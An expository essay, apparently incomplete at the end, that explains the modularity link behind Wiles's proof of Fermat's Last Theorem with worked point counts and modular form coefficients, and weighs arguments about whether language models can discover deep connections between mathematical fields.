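# Links between distant fields of mathematics, and whether AI can find them: the case of Fermat's Last Theorem

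## Elliptic curves, modular forms and what it means to connect two fields

Number theorists study whole numbers, geometers study shapes and analysts study functions, each with their own methods and open questions. Two fields are linked when the objects, theorems or methods of one bear on the other, and some of the most celebrated results in mathematics came from links that hardly anyone had expected. The standard example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that had gone unproved for more than 350 years. Wiles proved it in 1994 through a link between elliptic curves, which come from a certain kind of equation, and modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions.

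Such links are rare partly because few people know two distant fields well enough to notice that they might connect. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) points out that mastering one field absorbs most of a mathematician's career, and *Lessons from Chess* (Leykekhman, 2026) adds that research groups in the same department barely talk to one another. Even borrowing a single technique takes a lot of work. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, who used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether anything in it would apply to his problem.

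Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, were trained on the literature of all these fields. Leykekhman expects them to find connections between fields wherever connections exist, but this is an opinion he has not tested. By the summer of 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) described AI systems as already finding connections between distant fields. Whether they can find links as deep as the one behind Wiles's proof, and whether the links they find help human mathematicians, depends a good deal on what counts as a link and which part of the work counts as finding it. Wiles's link is a good example for settling both definitions because a reader who knows school algebra can check an instance of it by hand.

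### Fermat's Last Theorem

The equation x² + y² = z² has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has none when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, remarking that he had a proof too long to fit there. Mathematicians now accept that he was mistaken about the proof, according to Bellos's *A glimpse of the Laureate's work*, an account for the Abel Prize.

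The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses elliptic curves and modular forms, though neither appears in the theorem's statement. A solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve with no matching modular form, and Wiles proved that curves of that type always have a match. Defining a match takes some arithmetic.

### Counting points on an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve is the curve of a cubic equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are fixed numbers and the curve has no singular points (sharp tips or places where it crosses itself). A line through two points of the curve generally meets it in a third, and mathematicians define addition of points so that any three points on a line add up to zero. To make this work in every case, they include one extra point, the point at infinity, which lies on every vertical line and serves as the zero.

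Finding all the points whose coordinates are fractions can be very hard. It is much easier to solve the equation modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only remainders after division by p. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 leaves remainder 2. Now x and y have only p possible values each, and one can simply try them all. For a given x there are usually either two values of y that work or none, about equally often, so one expects roughly p solutions, or p + 1 points with the point at infinity. The number a_p records how far the true count falls short of that:

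a_p = p + 1 − (number of points modulo p).

It is negative when the curve has more points than expected. Helmut Hasse proved that it always lies between −2√p and 2√p.

In *Galois representations and modular forms*, Ribet uses the curve y² + y = x³ − x² as his example. LMFDB, an online database of elliptic curves and modular forms, lists it as "The first elliptic curve in nature". The substitution X = 36x − 12, Y = 216y + 108 puts it in the shape y² = x³ + ax + b, giving Y² = X³ − 432X + 8208. The original form is better for counting solutions modulo primes. Since 2 and 3 divide both 432 and 8208, the second form reduces modulo either prime to Y² = X³, which has a sharp tip and is not an elliptic curve.

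- **Modulo 2.** Both sides of the equation are 0 whatever x and y are. All four pairs (x, y) are solutions, and the point at infinity makes 5 points.
- **Modulo 3.** As y runs through 0, 1, 2, the left side takes the values 0, 2, 0. As x does the same, the right side takes the values 0, 0, 1. The only shared value is 0, which two choices of x and two of y produce. That gives four solutions and again 5 points.
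- **Modulo 5.** The left side runs through 0, 2, 1, 2, 0 and the right side through 0, 0, 4, 3, 3. Again they share only the value 0, so there are four solutions and 5 points.
- **Modulo 7.** The left side runs through 0, 2, 6, 5, 6, 2, 0 and the right side through 0, 0, 4, 4, 6, 2, 5. Here x = 0, 1, 4 and 5 each have two partners, x = 6 has one (y = 3), and x = 2 and 3 have none. That makes nine solutions and 10 points.

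The values of a_p are therefore 3 − 5 = −2, 4 − 5 = −1, 6 − 5 = 1 and 8 − 10 = −2.

All four counts are multiples of 5, and Ribet explains why. Five points on the curve are easy to find: the point at infinity, (0, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Adding any two of them gives another of the five, so they form a group inside the larger group of all points modulo p, and the size of a group inside a finite group divides the size of the whole. The argument works for every prime except 11, because modulo 11 the curve has a singular point. Combined with Hasse's bound, it shows without testing any pairs that the count modulo 2 and the count modulo 3 must both be 5. Modulo 7 it allows both 5 and 10, and for larger primes it leaves more and more possibilities, so it does not give a formula for a_p.

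### A function with the same numbers

The formula comes from a different part of mathematics. Complex numbers have the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and those with y greater than 0 make up the upper half of the complex plane. A modular form is a function f on this half-plane with very strong symmetry. For the kind that concerns elliptic curves, the symmetry is

f((az + b)/(cz + d)) = (cz + d)² f(z)

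for all whole numbers a, b, c, d with ad − bc = 1 and c divisible by a fixed whole number N, the level of the form. (The function must also be smooth and must vanish in a suitable sense at the edge of the half-plane.) One of these conditions, with a = b = d = 1 and c = 0, is simply f(z + 1) = f(z). A smooth function that repeats in this way is a series in powers of q = e^(2πiz), and the coefficients of that series are what matter here.

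There are infinitely many other conditions, and very few functions meet them all. As Ribet notes, apart from the constant function 0 there is none at any level up to 10. At level 11 there is exactly one, up to multiplication by a constant:

q ∏ (1 − qⁿ)² (1 − q¹¹ⁿ)²,

where ∏ means the product over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To find its coefficients up to q⁷ one can ignore the factors with 11, which make no difference before q¹². Multiplying out (1 − q)(1 − q²)(1 − q³)(1 − q⁴)(1 − q⁵)(1 − q⁶), most terms cancel, and up to the sixth power only 1 − q − q² + q⁵ remains. Its square begins

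1 − 2q − q² + 2q³ + q⁴ + 2q⁵ − 2q⁶,

and the q in front raises every power by one:

q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

The coefficients of q², q³, q⁵ and q⁷ are −2, −1, 1 and −2.

| Prime p | Points on the curve modulo p | a_p | Coefficient of q to the power p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 10 | −2 | −2 |
| 13 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The last row is a better test than the others because the factors with 11 now matter. Without them, the coefficient of q¹³ would be 0. LMFDB lists many more coefficients. For example, the coefficient at the prime 89 is 15, so we can tell that the curve has 90 − 15 = 75 points modulo 89 without trying all 7,921 pairs.

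The coefficients at prime exponents determine all the others. For a prime p other than 11, *Understanding Fermat's Last Theorem's Proofs* (2025) gives the coefficient at exponent p² as a_p² − p, so q⁴ has coefficient (−2)² − 2 = 2. The coefficient of q⁶ is the product of those of q² and q³.

### Why the match is surprising, and what modularity is

The infinite product has no visible connection to a cubic equation, nor does counting remainders appear to involve functions of a complex variable. Robert Fricke and Felix Klein had studied the coefficients of this product, as *Euler-Kronecker constants of modular forms* (2024) notes, long before anyone proposed a general link with elliptic curves. The two subjects grew out of different questions, and different people worked on them in different terms. Thorne, surveying the subject after the proofs were complete, still finds "no a priori reason"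 to expect that every elliptic curve over the rationals has a partner among the modular forms, and Ribet calls the identity "astounding".

For this curve, there was an explanation well before Wiles. Martin Eichler and Goro Shimura had shown how to construct an elliptic curve from a suitable modular form with whole-number coefficients, so that the numbers a_p of the curve are the coefficients of the form. The curve above arises in this way, but nobody knew whether every curve does. There was no evident reason why a cubic equation written down at random should have a matching modular form.

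An elliptic curve is modular if its numbers a_p are the coefficients of q to the power p in some modular form, for every prime p outside a finite list of exceptions. The modularity theorem, known for decades as the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, states that every elliptic curve over the rational numbers (one whose equation has fractions or whole numbers as coefficients) is modular. The precise version also specifies the level of the matching form, which equals the curve's conductor, a whole number computed from its equation whose prime factors are exactly the exceptional primes. For the example curve, the conductor is 11. This makes the claim highly testable, because the forms of a given level are all built from a finite set, and a single curve with no matching form at the right level would have disproved it.

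### Tool transfer and correspondence

Modularity is a correspondence, a link that systematically matches the objects of one field with those of another. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math's Mysterious Langlands Program Really About?* (2026) works through a correspondence for a simpler equation, x³ = 2. In one modular form, of a slightly different kind from the one above, the coefficient of q to the power p is one less than the number of solutions of x³ = 2 modulo p. The equation has three solutions modulo 31 (4, 7 and 20), so the coefficient of q³¹ is 2, and it has none modulo 13, so the coefficient of q¹³ is −1. Robert Langlands conjectured in 1967 that such correspondences form a vast family, and modularity turned out to be part of it.

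A tool transfer is a more modest link, in which an existing theorem or method from one field settles a question in another without necessarily producing a dictionary between the two. The explanation of the multiples of 5 was a small example, since it used a general fact about finite groups to answer a question about counting solutions. A much larger example came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to refute the unit distance conjecture in plane geometry. The Schneier on Security essay *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) classifies that result as a new application of known techniques.

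The difference matters for judging AI because a tool transfer needs someone who knows the tool and thinks of trying it, while a correspondence may need concepts that do not exist yet. The two are related because once mathematicians have proved a correspondence, they can use it repeatedly to translate questions from one field into the other, and each translation is a tool transfer. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used modularity in this way.

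### Four stages of work on a link

Finding the link between elliptic curves and modular forms took 46 years, and the work falls into four stages that different people carried out.

At a 1955 conference in Japan, Yutaka Taniyama tentatively asked whether elliptic curves might be related to modular forms. Such a question can be fruitful even when it is too vague to be true or false. Stating the link exactly was a separate achievement, which Ribet credits to Shimura in the early 1960s.

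Another approach is to test individual cases, as in the comparison of coefficients above. For some curves, one can also prove the match. *Explicit modularity for a CM elliptic curve* (2025) proves it by fairly elementary means for y² = x³ + 4x, whose partner is q ∏ (1 − q⁴ⁿ)² (1 − q⁸ⁿ)². That curve has an extra symmetry, taking (x, y) to (−x, iy), and in 1971 Shimura proved modularity for all curves over the rationals with extra symmetries of this type. His result was encouraging evidence, but such curves are exceptional, and they never include the curves relevant to Fermat's Last Theorem.

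Proving the link in general was much harder. Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved modularity for the large class of curves that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. Breuil, Conrad and colleagues (2001) proved it for the remaining curves in *On the modularity of elliptic curves over Q*.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of ability at another. Taniyama could ask the question without any idea how to prove it, and a system that proves a precise statement it was given has not shown that it could have come up with the statement. Discussions of AI in mathematics tend to begin late in this sequence. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, also divides problem solving into stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting it accepted, and adding the result to textbooks. Gangloff objects that all of these stages presuppose a claim to prove. In the case of modularity, arriving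 at the claim was a large part of the achievement.

### Language models and Lean

A language model is a computer program that uses the text so far to calculate which word is likely to come next. *Hostages* (2026) describes the ingredients as fairly elementary mathematics on an astonishing scale: a very large network of simple functions that represents words as lists of numbers, and a training procedure that adjusts the network step by step to improve its predictions. The models that do research mathematics also write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Henry Kvinge, a mathematician who studies these models at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, explains in the laboratory's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) that a model may be able to memorize the solutions to a vast number of problems, whereas people have limited memories and so have to look for simple general rules. When a model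 produces a link, it is therefore always worth asking whether the link was already in the text it was trained on.

A computer can increasingly settle whether the proof is correct. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough that a small program, the kernel, can check that each step follows from the ones before. As Tao puts it, the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. People still have to make sure that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they meant. The kernel also does not test whether anyone can learn from the proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a report by Maryna Viazovska and coauthors that distinguishes a proof the kernel accepts from code that other mathematicians can read, maintain and reuse.

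## Two answers to whether AI can find links between fields

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the system that wrote it could have found the link the proof depends on. There are two main answers to whether it could have. The argument from breadth is that distant fields stay unconnected mostly because nobody has read enough of both, and a language model's training covers nearly everything. The argument from new theory is that models recombine existing mathematical tools, but the deepest links need concepts that do not exist yet. The two answers overlap, because many people who stress new theory accept that a model can carry a known theorem from one field to another.

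### The argument from breadth

Henry Kvinge (2026), in *Can AI Help Us Find Hidden Connections Across Mathematics?*, says links are hard to find because they require both insight and broad knowledge. He suspects insight is ultimately the limiting factor. To show why breadth is also difficult, he says he can roughly follow almost any session at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but feels lucky to understand the first five minutes of a talk outside his area at the Joint Mathematics Meetings.

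Vocabulary makes matters worse. Two equivalent theorems can look completely unrelated in the jargon of different fields, and Kvinge notes that mathematicians have rediscovered the same results several times for this reason. A textbook case shows how it happens. Someone trained in linear algebra talks about a vector space together with a linear map from the space to itself. Someone trained in ring theory talks about a module over the polynomials in one variable. These are the same thing, since multiplying by the variable amounts to applying the map, and so every theorem about one is a theorem about the other. But a search for either phrase will not turn up the other. Algebraists all know this particular translation. The argument from breadth supposes that there are many more which nobody knows, because the people who use the two vocabularies never meet. (Kvinge and his students have tested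 whether small models can recognise such pairs.)

Finding existing results in the literature is useful in itself. OpenAI once announced that its model had solved several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, then clarified that the model had found existing solutions that the maintainers of a database of the problems had missed. Kvinge recalls some disappointment among AI researchers, while many mathematicians he knows thought the capability was incredibly useful. It is useful because transferring a tool between fields also begins when someone finds a published theorem that does what they need, although that theorem comes from another field and was meant for something else.

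Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, describes three ways AI can help: checking proofs from the axioms up, finding patterns in mathematical data, and what he calls meta-mathematics, which relies on a language model's exposure to essentially the whole literature. He calls an AI that has "read" all of contemporary mathematics and answers questions at will "a force to be reckoned with". His evidence was anecdotal but first-hand. In May 2025 he was one of about thirty people whom Epoch AI, a research group, brought together to help test models on research-level problems. The models solved between 10 and 30 percent of the problems, and the group agreed that using them often felt like talking to an experienced colleague. This matters for links between fields because mathematicians in every field can consult the same model.

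A model can also make far more failed attempts than a person can. Borrowing a tool from a remote field takes so much work that mathematicians rarely try it when the chance of success is small. Timothy Gowers (2026) notes in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models certainly know a lot of mathematics and work fast enough to fail many times before they succeed. It may therefore be worth spending a few minutes of computing on a connection with one chance in a thousand of working, even though it would not be worth a month of a mathematician's time.

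### Undiscovered public knowledge

The idea that discoveries lie scattered through published work is much older than language models. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, developed it in the mid-1980s under the name "undiscovered public knowledge". *Collaborative development of the Arrowsmith two node search interface* quotes his image of a puzzle whose pieces different people have made independently and which, when assembled, reveals a pattern that nobody designed.

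Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, trace the problem to specialisation. When a specialty grows too large for researchers to follow, it splits. This keeps each researcher's reading manageable, but the number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. Doubling the specialties from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900.

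Swanson looked for pairs of groups of papers in which one group shows that A influences B and the other shows that B influences C. Anyone who read both groups would suspect that A influences C. If neither group cites the other, and no other paper cites them together, it is possible that nobody has made that connection.

In his first example, A was fish oil and C was Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers. Swanson compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous, with 34 articles on how such changes might help Raynaud patients, some of whom have abnormally viscous blood. The obvious conclusion was that fish oil might help these patients, but no one had published it until Swanson, who reached it by reading alone, did so in 1986. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a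 clinical trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the cold had risen from about 31 to 46 minutes in the fish-oil group. The benefit appeared only in patients with the primary form of the condition, which no other disease causes, so this small trial supports only part of Swanson's prediction.

By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had collected seven examples and written a program called Arrowsmith. It listed the words that the article titles of two literatures shared, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones, and a person then judged which shared words were meaningful. They thought it would be hard to do without the person, because judging whether an association is meaningful takes expertise and their programs couldn't handle the ambiguity of ordinary language. Language models handle the meaning of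 text much better than a program that compares title words, so Swanson's idea looks more promising now than when he proposed it.

It may even suit mathematics better than medicine. Fish oil thins the blood, and thinner blood might help patients, but together these are only a reason to run a trial, as Swanson and Smalheiser say. In mathematics, if one paper proves that every object of type A has property B, and another proves that every object with property B has property C, then it follows that every object of type A has property C, with no further evidence needed. But B has to be exactly the same property in both papers, and the papers may use unrelated names for it.

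The essay *it's in the literature* (2026) gives an example of this happening in mathematics without AI. The Gaussian correlation inequality concerns two convex shapes symmetric about the same centre. If someone throws a dart at the centre with errors that follow the bell curve, the chance of hitting both shapes is at least the product of the separate chances. People working on the inequality expected the proof to use very difficult convex geometry. Thomas Royen, a retired statistician from the pharmaceutical industry, realised that a couple of standard formulas from his own field would prove a more general statement. The formulas were already in print, but the people who knew them were not the people who cared about the inequality.

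*it's in the literature* proposes that this is roughly how language models got their recent results, and that they could fill such gaps on an industrial scale. It also doubts that the era-defining breakthroughs in mathematics came about this way. Royen needed no new concepts, but those who argue from new theory think the most important links require them.

### Tools that exist and theory that does not

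Gangloff starts by denying that mathematical creativity is a single ability. He describes four ways new mathematics has arisen, without claiming the list is complete. For three of them, he separates what current models can plausibly do from what he thinks they cannot.

| Source of new mathematics | Gangloff's example | Plausibly within reach | Out of reach, he argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising something people already do | Turing turning a clerk who follows rules into a mathematical object | Judging a proposed formalisation by the theorems it yields | Choosing what to formalise |
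| Importing an idea from the sciences | Entropy, from physics to abstract dynamical systems | Perhaps, given AI systems that can experiment on a simulated world | Unclear until such systems exist |
| Solving a hard problem | Galois's use of groups to explain which equations have solutions by radicals | Finding an example or counterexample | Reorganising a field around a new kind of object |
| Linking distant fields | Algebraic and geometric properties of knots | Spotting a relation between quantities computable on both sides | Inventing the machinery where nothing connects the two sides |

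His last row matters most here. He calls the easier case a plug, where a dictionary between the fields already exists or appears once someone computes the right quantities on each side. The harder case is a gap, where mathematicians must first invent something intermediate. He illustrates the difference with a 2021 experiment by Alex Davies and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict one kind of knot invariant (a quantity that stays the same however one deforms the knot) from others that come from a different branch of the subject. The network's success revealed a strong correlation, but a human mathematician then had to construct the theorem that explained it. That system was not a language model and could not write proofs, so the experiment is better as an illustration of Gangloff's distinction than as evidence of the limits of today's models.

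Finding a link can require a new concept, as it did with entropy. A Bernoulli shift is a system that produces endless sequences of independent random draws from a fixed set of symbols with fixed probabilities. By the 1950s, mathematicians wanted to know when two Bernoulli shifts are the same, meaning that the sequences of one can be recoded as sequences of the other and back, ignoring a set of sequences with probability zero. No quantity they knew could tell most pairs apart. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai then adapted entropy from statistical physics. The entropy of a Bernoulli shift is the sum of p log(1/p) over its symbols, where p is the probability of each symbol. With logarithms to base 2, four equally likely symbols give 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2. Five symbols with probabilities ½, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛ and ⅛ also give ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2. Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that Bernoulli shifts with equal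 entropy are the same, so these two are the same despite having different numbers of symbols. Before Kolmogorov and Sinai, searching for a pattern among the quantities mathematicians already computed for these systems would not have helped, because the right quantity was not among them.

Gangloff argues that a language model cannot take such a step because it recombines a large repertoire of moves learned in training, including informal fragments of reasoning as well as named theorems. Recombination is a kind of search, and a search requires a specified type of target, such as a set of points, a sequence, or a proof of a given statement. More computing power makes the search more thorough but does not add new types. If this is right, some mathematics is out of reach for language models, however long they run.

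The argument depends heavily on that "if", and Gangloff says that his account of how models work is a conjecture. He infers it largely from systems that choose for themselves what to search for, whose headline results are nearly all examples and constructions. But the choice of problems would produce much the same pattern. Yang-Hui He points out that most of the 67 problems in one large study with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error, were to find numerical bounds or counterexamples, which a computer can score particularly easily. Nobody has an automatic score for how good a new theory is, so it is unsurprising that systems built around automatic scores have not produced a good one.

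It is also hard to say what counts as new, because every definition uses earlier concepts and so all of mathematics is, in a sense, recombination. Gangloff suggests as a rule of thumb that a counterexample tends to be long and specific to its problem, whereas a genuinely new concept tends to be short and lets mathematicians prove results that nobody could before.

Gangloff says what would refute him. His general claim fails if scaled-up search alone produces a new basic concept, as opposed to a better member of a familiar category. His claim about choosing what to formalise fails if a system proposes a new category of object whose consequences later vindicate it. He knew of no such case in August 2026 and called his position "a bet that could lose". Refuting it might take a long time, because by his own standard one recognises a new concept by what follows from it. Ornstein's theorem came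 more than a decade after the work of Kolmogorov and Sinai, so if a model had invented an equally good concept this year, we could not yet recognise it by Gangloff's test.

### The jump to new axioms

Gangloff was responding to *LLMs can't jump* (2026), in which Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher, makes a related argument about physics. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. In deduction, we know that all the beans in the bag are white and that certain beans came from it, so we conclude that those beans are white. In induction, we take many handfuls from the bag, see only white beans, and conclude that all the beans in it are white. In abduction, we find some white beans on a table near a bag of white beans and guess that they came from the bag. Abduction is the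 least secure of the three, and its more ambitious form involves proposing a new rule to explain something surprising.

Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. His case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein could not have reached it by induction, he says, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass on which gravity acts, and astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein could not have reached the theory by deduction either, because he needed new premises. He got the crucial one by imagining a physicist in an elevator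 accelerating through empty space. Objects released there appear to fall exactly as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same.

Zahavy thinks that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and even catch the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. But he thinks it could not come up with the assumptions, because it lacks a body, or at least a simulated world in which to act and feel the results.

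Zahavy says that his proposal is for the physical sciences. He thinks that mathematics also requires a jump, but one that starts from "the abstract landscape of formal systems" instead of the physical world. This seems to me to weaken the argument considerably, because a model can work with formal systems directly. It can count points on a thousand elliptic curves or check a lemma in Lean, and the results are as real to mathematics as a falling object is to physics. It is also not obvious what bodily sensation could have suggested modularity to Taniyama.

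Others have disputed the role of the body even in physics. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, consider Max Planck's 1900 solution to the problem of how hot objects radiate. They agree that neither induction nor deduction could have produced his postulate, but suggest that machines lack some physical mechanism that penalizes mistakes enough to force a change of mind. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of the dispute on fourteen models with 259 problems. In each problem, the data suggest a default answer that the stated constraints rule out, and the model has to find a correct alternative. Several models could do so reliably. This is some evidence against the idea that models are stuck with the most familiar continuation, but the experimenters supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to think of his own.

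### Trying many ideas or digging into one

The mathematician Daniel Litt discussed the mathematical version of the problem in his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*. According to a reader's comment on *it's in the literature*, Litt saw little sign of models building theory on their own, that is, creating new frameworks rather than proving results inside existing ones. As a possible explanation, the commenter suggests that people build theories partly because they have to compress what they know. The limitations that make people overlook a connection may also drive them to invent a framework. If so, a model's enormous memory would help it find tool transfers but also remove a reason to look for new theory.

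By August, Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, had much stronger results to consider. OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain precise sense. Another concerned how many points are needed to force a triangle of a single colour when every two points are joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's model proved that the number needed grows faster than any exponential as k increases. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this question settled in his lifetime.

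Gowers noticed that nearly all of the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains the difference by saying that a counterexample requires only one object, and a model can keep guessing until it finds one. Gowers doubted that the logical form of a statement matters much, because mathematicians look for things that exist all the time, even while proving a general theorem. They might look for a stronger statement that makes an induction work, or an intermediate property that connects two others. Models also prove difficult general theorems. He suspected that they are good at trying a lot of ideas, not necessarily very original ones, until one works. He thought people were still better where the right method is to dig deeper into one problem until the solution becomes clear.

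Some ways of finding an example suit the first style well, such as running through a stock of standard examples or picking an object at random and showing that it probably works. Others require judgment along the way. For instance, one can start by assuming almost nothing about the object, try to prove that it has the desired property, and use each obstacle in the proof to narrow down what the object must be. At every stage one has to sense whether one is getting closer, an ability Gowers calls a "nose". If an argument takes twelve steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are a trillion paths to explore, but only 4,096 for someone who can discard all but two moves at each step.

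His evidence is informal. Experts who studied several AI solutions were amazed at first, but then decided that the approach was not all that novel and that a suitable person with the right small hint could have found it quite easily. In his own conversations with ChatGPT, the model often reported that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without visible progress. He also explains why models might be slow to develop a nose for promising directions. Published proofs leave out the false starts, so models have few examples of which directions turned out to be fruitful, and a system that can search widely gains little from searching selectively. He suggests penalising models in training for exploring too many dead ends.

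A partial substitute for a nose may already exist. According to the comment that mentions Litt, Tudor Achim, head of the AI company Harmonic, says that his company's models generate a wide tree of mostly wrong approaches, which a formal verifier then prunes. This removes false steps very effectively, but it doesn't remove true statements that lead nowhere, which are the ones Gowers thinks require a nose.

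Gowers's account applies to both kinds of link. Many tool transfers involve a wide but shallow search, because there are thousands of theorems one might borrow but the argument is fairly short once one has the right theorem. A correspondence that needs new theory requires a much deeper search. Gangloff cites Gowers, with some justification, as independent support for his own dividing line. But Gowers doesn't claim that anything is out of reach in principle. He allows that a nose may emerge from ordinary training within a year or two, and thinks models will probably overcome the difficulty quite soon. A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem would convince him that they had. That problem asks how many cards one can lay out in a generalised version of the card game Set without creating a set. The solution used a method unlike anything he had considered and greatly improved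 on the previous bounds, and other mathematicians rushed to find out what else the method could do.

### Where the two answers part

Kvinge grants that insight probably matters more than breadth in the end, and Gangloff grants that AI systems are not limited by a lifetime of specialisation in the way people are. Their remaining disagreement is fairly specific, and some of it can be tested.

One question is whether models notice links without being asked to look for them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why systems that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, when a moderately intelligent person with the same memory surely would have. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) reprints his question, which the blog had earlier answered by suggesting that perhaps they had and nobody had asked them. Mathematical results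 since then have made the question as he put it out of date, but a model that refutes a famous conjecture has still been told which problem to work on. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, proposes in *ai daydreaming* that models should search for unexpected connections in the background, at considerable expense. The search would be expensive because even a library of 100,000 theorems contains about five billion pairs, almost all of them useless. Kvinge is interested in small, cheap models for a similar reason, since very few mathematicians could afford to run the best ones over every paper in the subject.

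Another question is whether a model can transfer a tool without help. Gangloff's theory allows for this, so a success would mainly confirm what both sides expect. It is harder to decide what "without help" means. Yang-Hui He describes a strict standard, the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. A discovery passes if it is automatic, with no human choosing the data, literature or algorithm; interpretable, so that an expert can make sense of it; and significant enough to interest mathematicians. In November 2025, he thought nothing had passed. Most AI results on famous problems fail the first condition because a person chose the problem. That condition seems too strict for judging tool transfer, where it is more useful to ask who thought of the tool and who made it work. The unit distance result of May 2026 is the obvious case to examine.

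Another question is whether a model can hold together a long argument that draws on many fields. Breadth ought to be a great advantage here, because one system can do what would otherwise take a team of specialists who struggle to understand one another. On Gowers's picture, however, such an argument should be hard to find, because each additional step multiplies the paths to search. Gangloff's view is compatible with either outcome, because even a very long argument might consist entirely of existing tools that fit together. Success would therefore be strong evidence that models have acquired something like a nose, but much weaker evidence that they can invent new concepts.

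The links behind Fermat's Last Theorem are hard to place under either answer. By Gangloff's definition, the match between the numbers a_p and a modular form's coefficients is reachable, because the quantities on both sides can be computed. But he counts the curve that tied modularity to Fermat's equation among the inventions that no search would have found. Proving modularity for the relevant curves was a separate task, which took Wiles seven years.

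## How Fermat's Last Theorem became a question about elliptic curves

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on two links. The first, modularity, connects elliptic curves with modular forms, and Taniyama was the first to suspect it, in 1955. The second connects Fermat's equation with elliptic curves and goes back to around 1970. No one saw until the mid-1980s that the two together might prove the theorem.

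The New York Times' *Goro Shimura, 89, Mathematician With Broad Impact, Is Dead* gives the usual short account, in which Taniyama posed some questions, Shimura helped refine them into a conjecture, and the conjecture appeared to have nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem. This account is accurate, but it omits why people believed the conjecture and makes elliptic curves and modular forms seem less closely related than they seemed to specialists.

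### What specialists already knew

Each complex number τ in the upper half-plane defines a grid of parallelograms whose corners are the numbers m + nτ, with m and n whole. Gluing together the opposite sides of one parallelogram makes the surface of a doughnut. Mazur (1991), in *Number Theory as Gadfly*, explains how Karl Weierstrass's functions turn this doughnut into the complex solutions of a cubic equation, so every τ gives an elliptic curve. Two numbers τ and τ′ give the same curve exactly when τ′ = (aτ + b)/(cτ + d) for whole numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc = 1. The definition of a modular form uses these same substitutions. Modular forms are therefore functions on a half-plane whose points represent elliptic curves, with many points representing the same curve.

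This theory concerns curves over the complex numbers and does not involve counting points modulo primes. For the counts, the connection came through a third object, the L-series. The numbers a_p of a curve determine a whole sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, …, much as the prime coefficients of a modular form determine the rest, and the L-series is

L(s) = a₁/1ˢ + a₂/2ˢ + a₃/3ˢ + …

The sum converges when the real part of s is greater than 3/2. Hasse conjectured that the function it defines there extends to all complex s, with a symmetry relating its values at s and 2 − s. Erich Hecke knew how to make a series of this kind from a modular form. In 1936 he proved a converse, that a series with the right symmetry must come from a modular form. Anyone who knew Hasse's conjecture and Hecke's theorem had some reason to expect that the series of an elliptic curve comes from a modular form.

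Harris (2020), in *Virtues of Priority*, points out that class field theory, the main achievement of algebraic number theory in the first half of the twentieth century, had already matched series that come from the symmetries of algebraic numbers with series that come from analysis. It did so only where the order of applying the symmetries makes no difference. Eichler treated the first example beyond that restriction in 1954, and Shimura spent much of the next twenty years generalising his work. The match at level 11 is an example of the relation they found.

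### Taniyama's question, Shimura's conjecture and Weil's test

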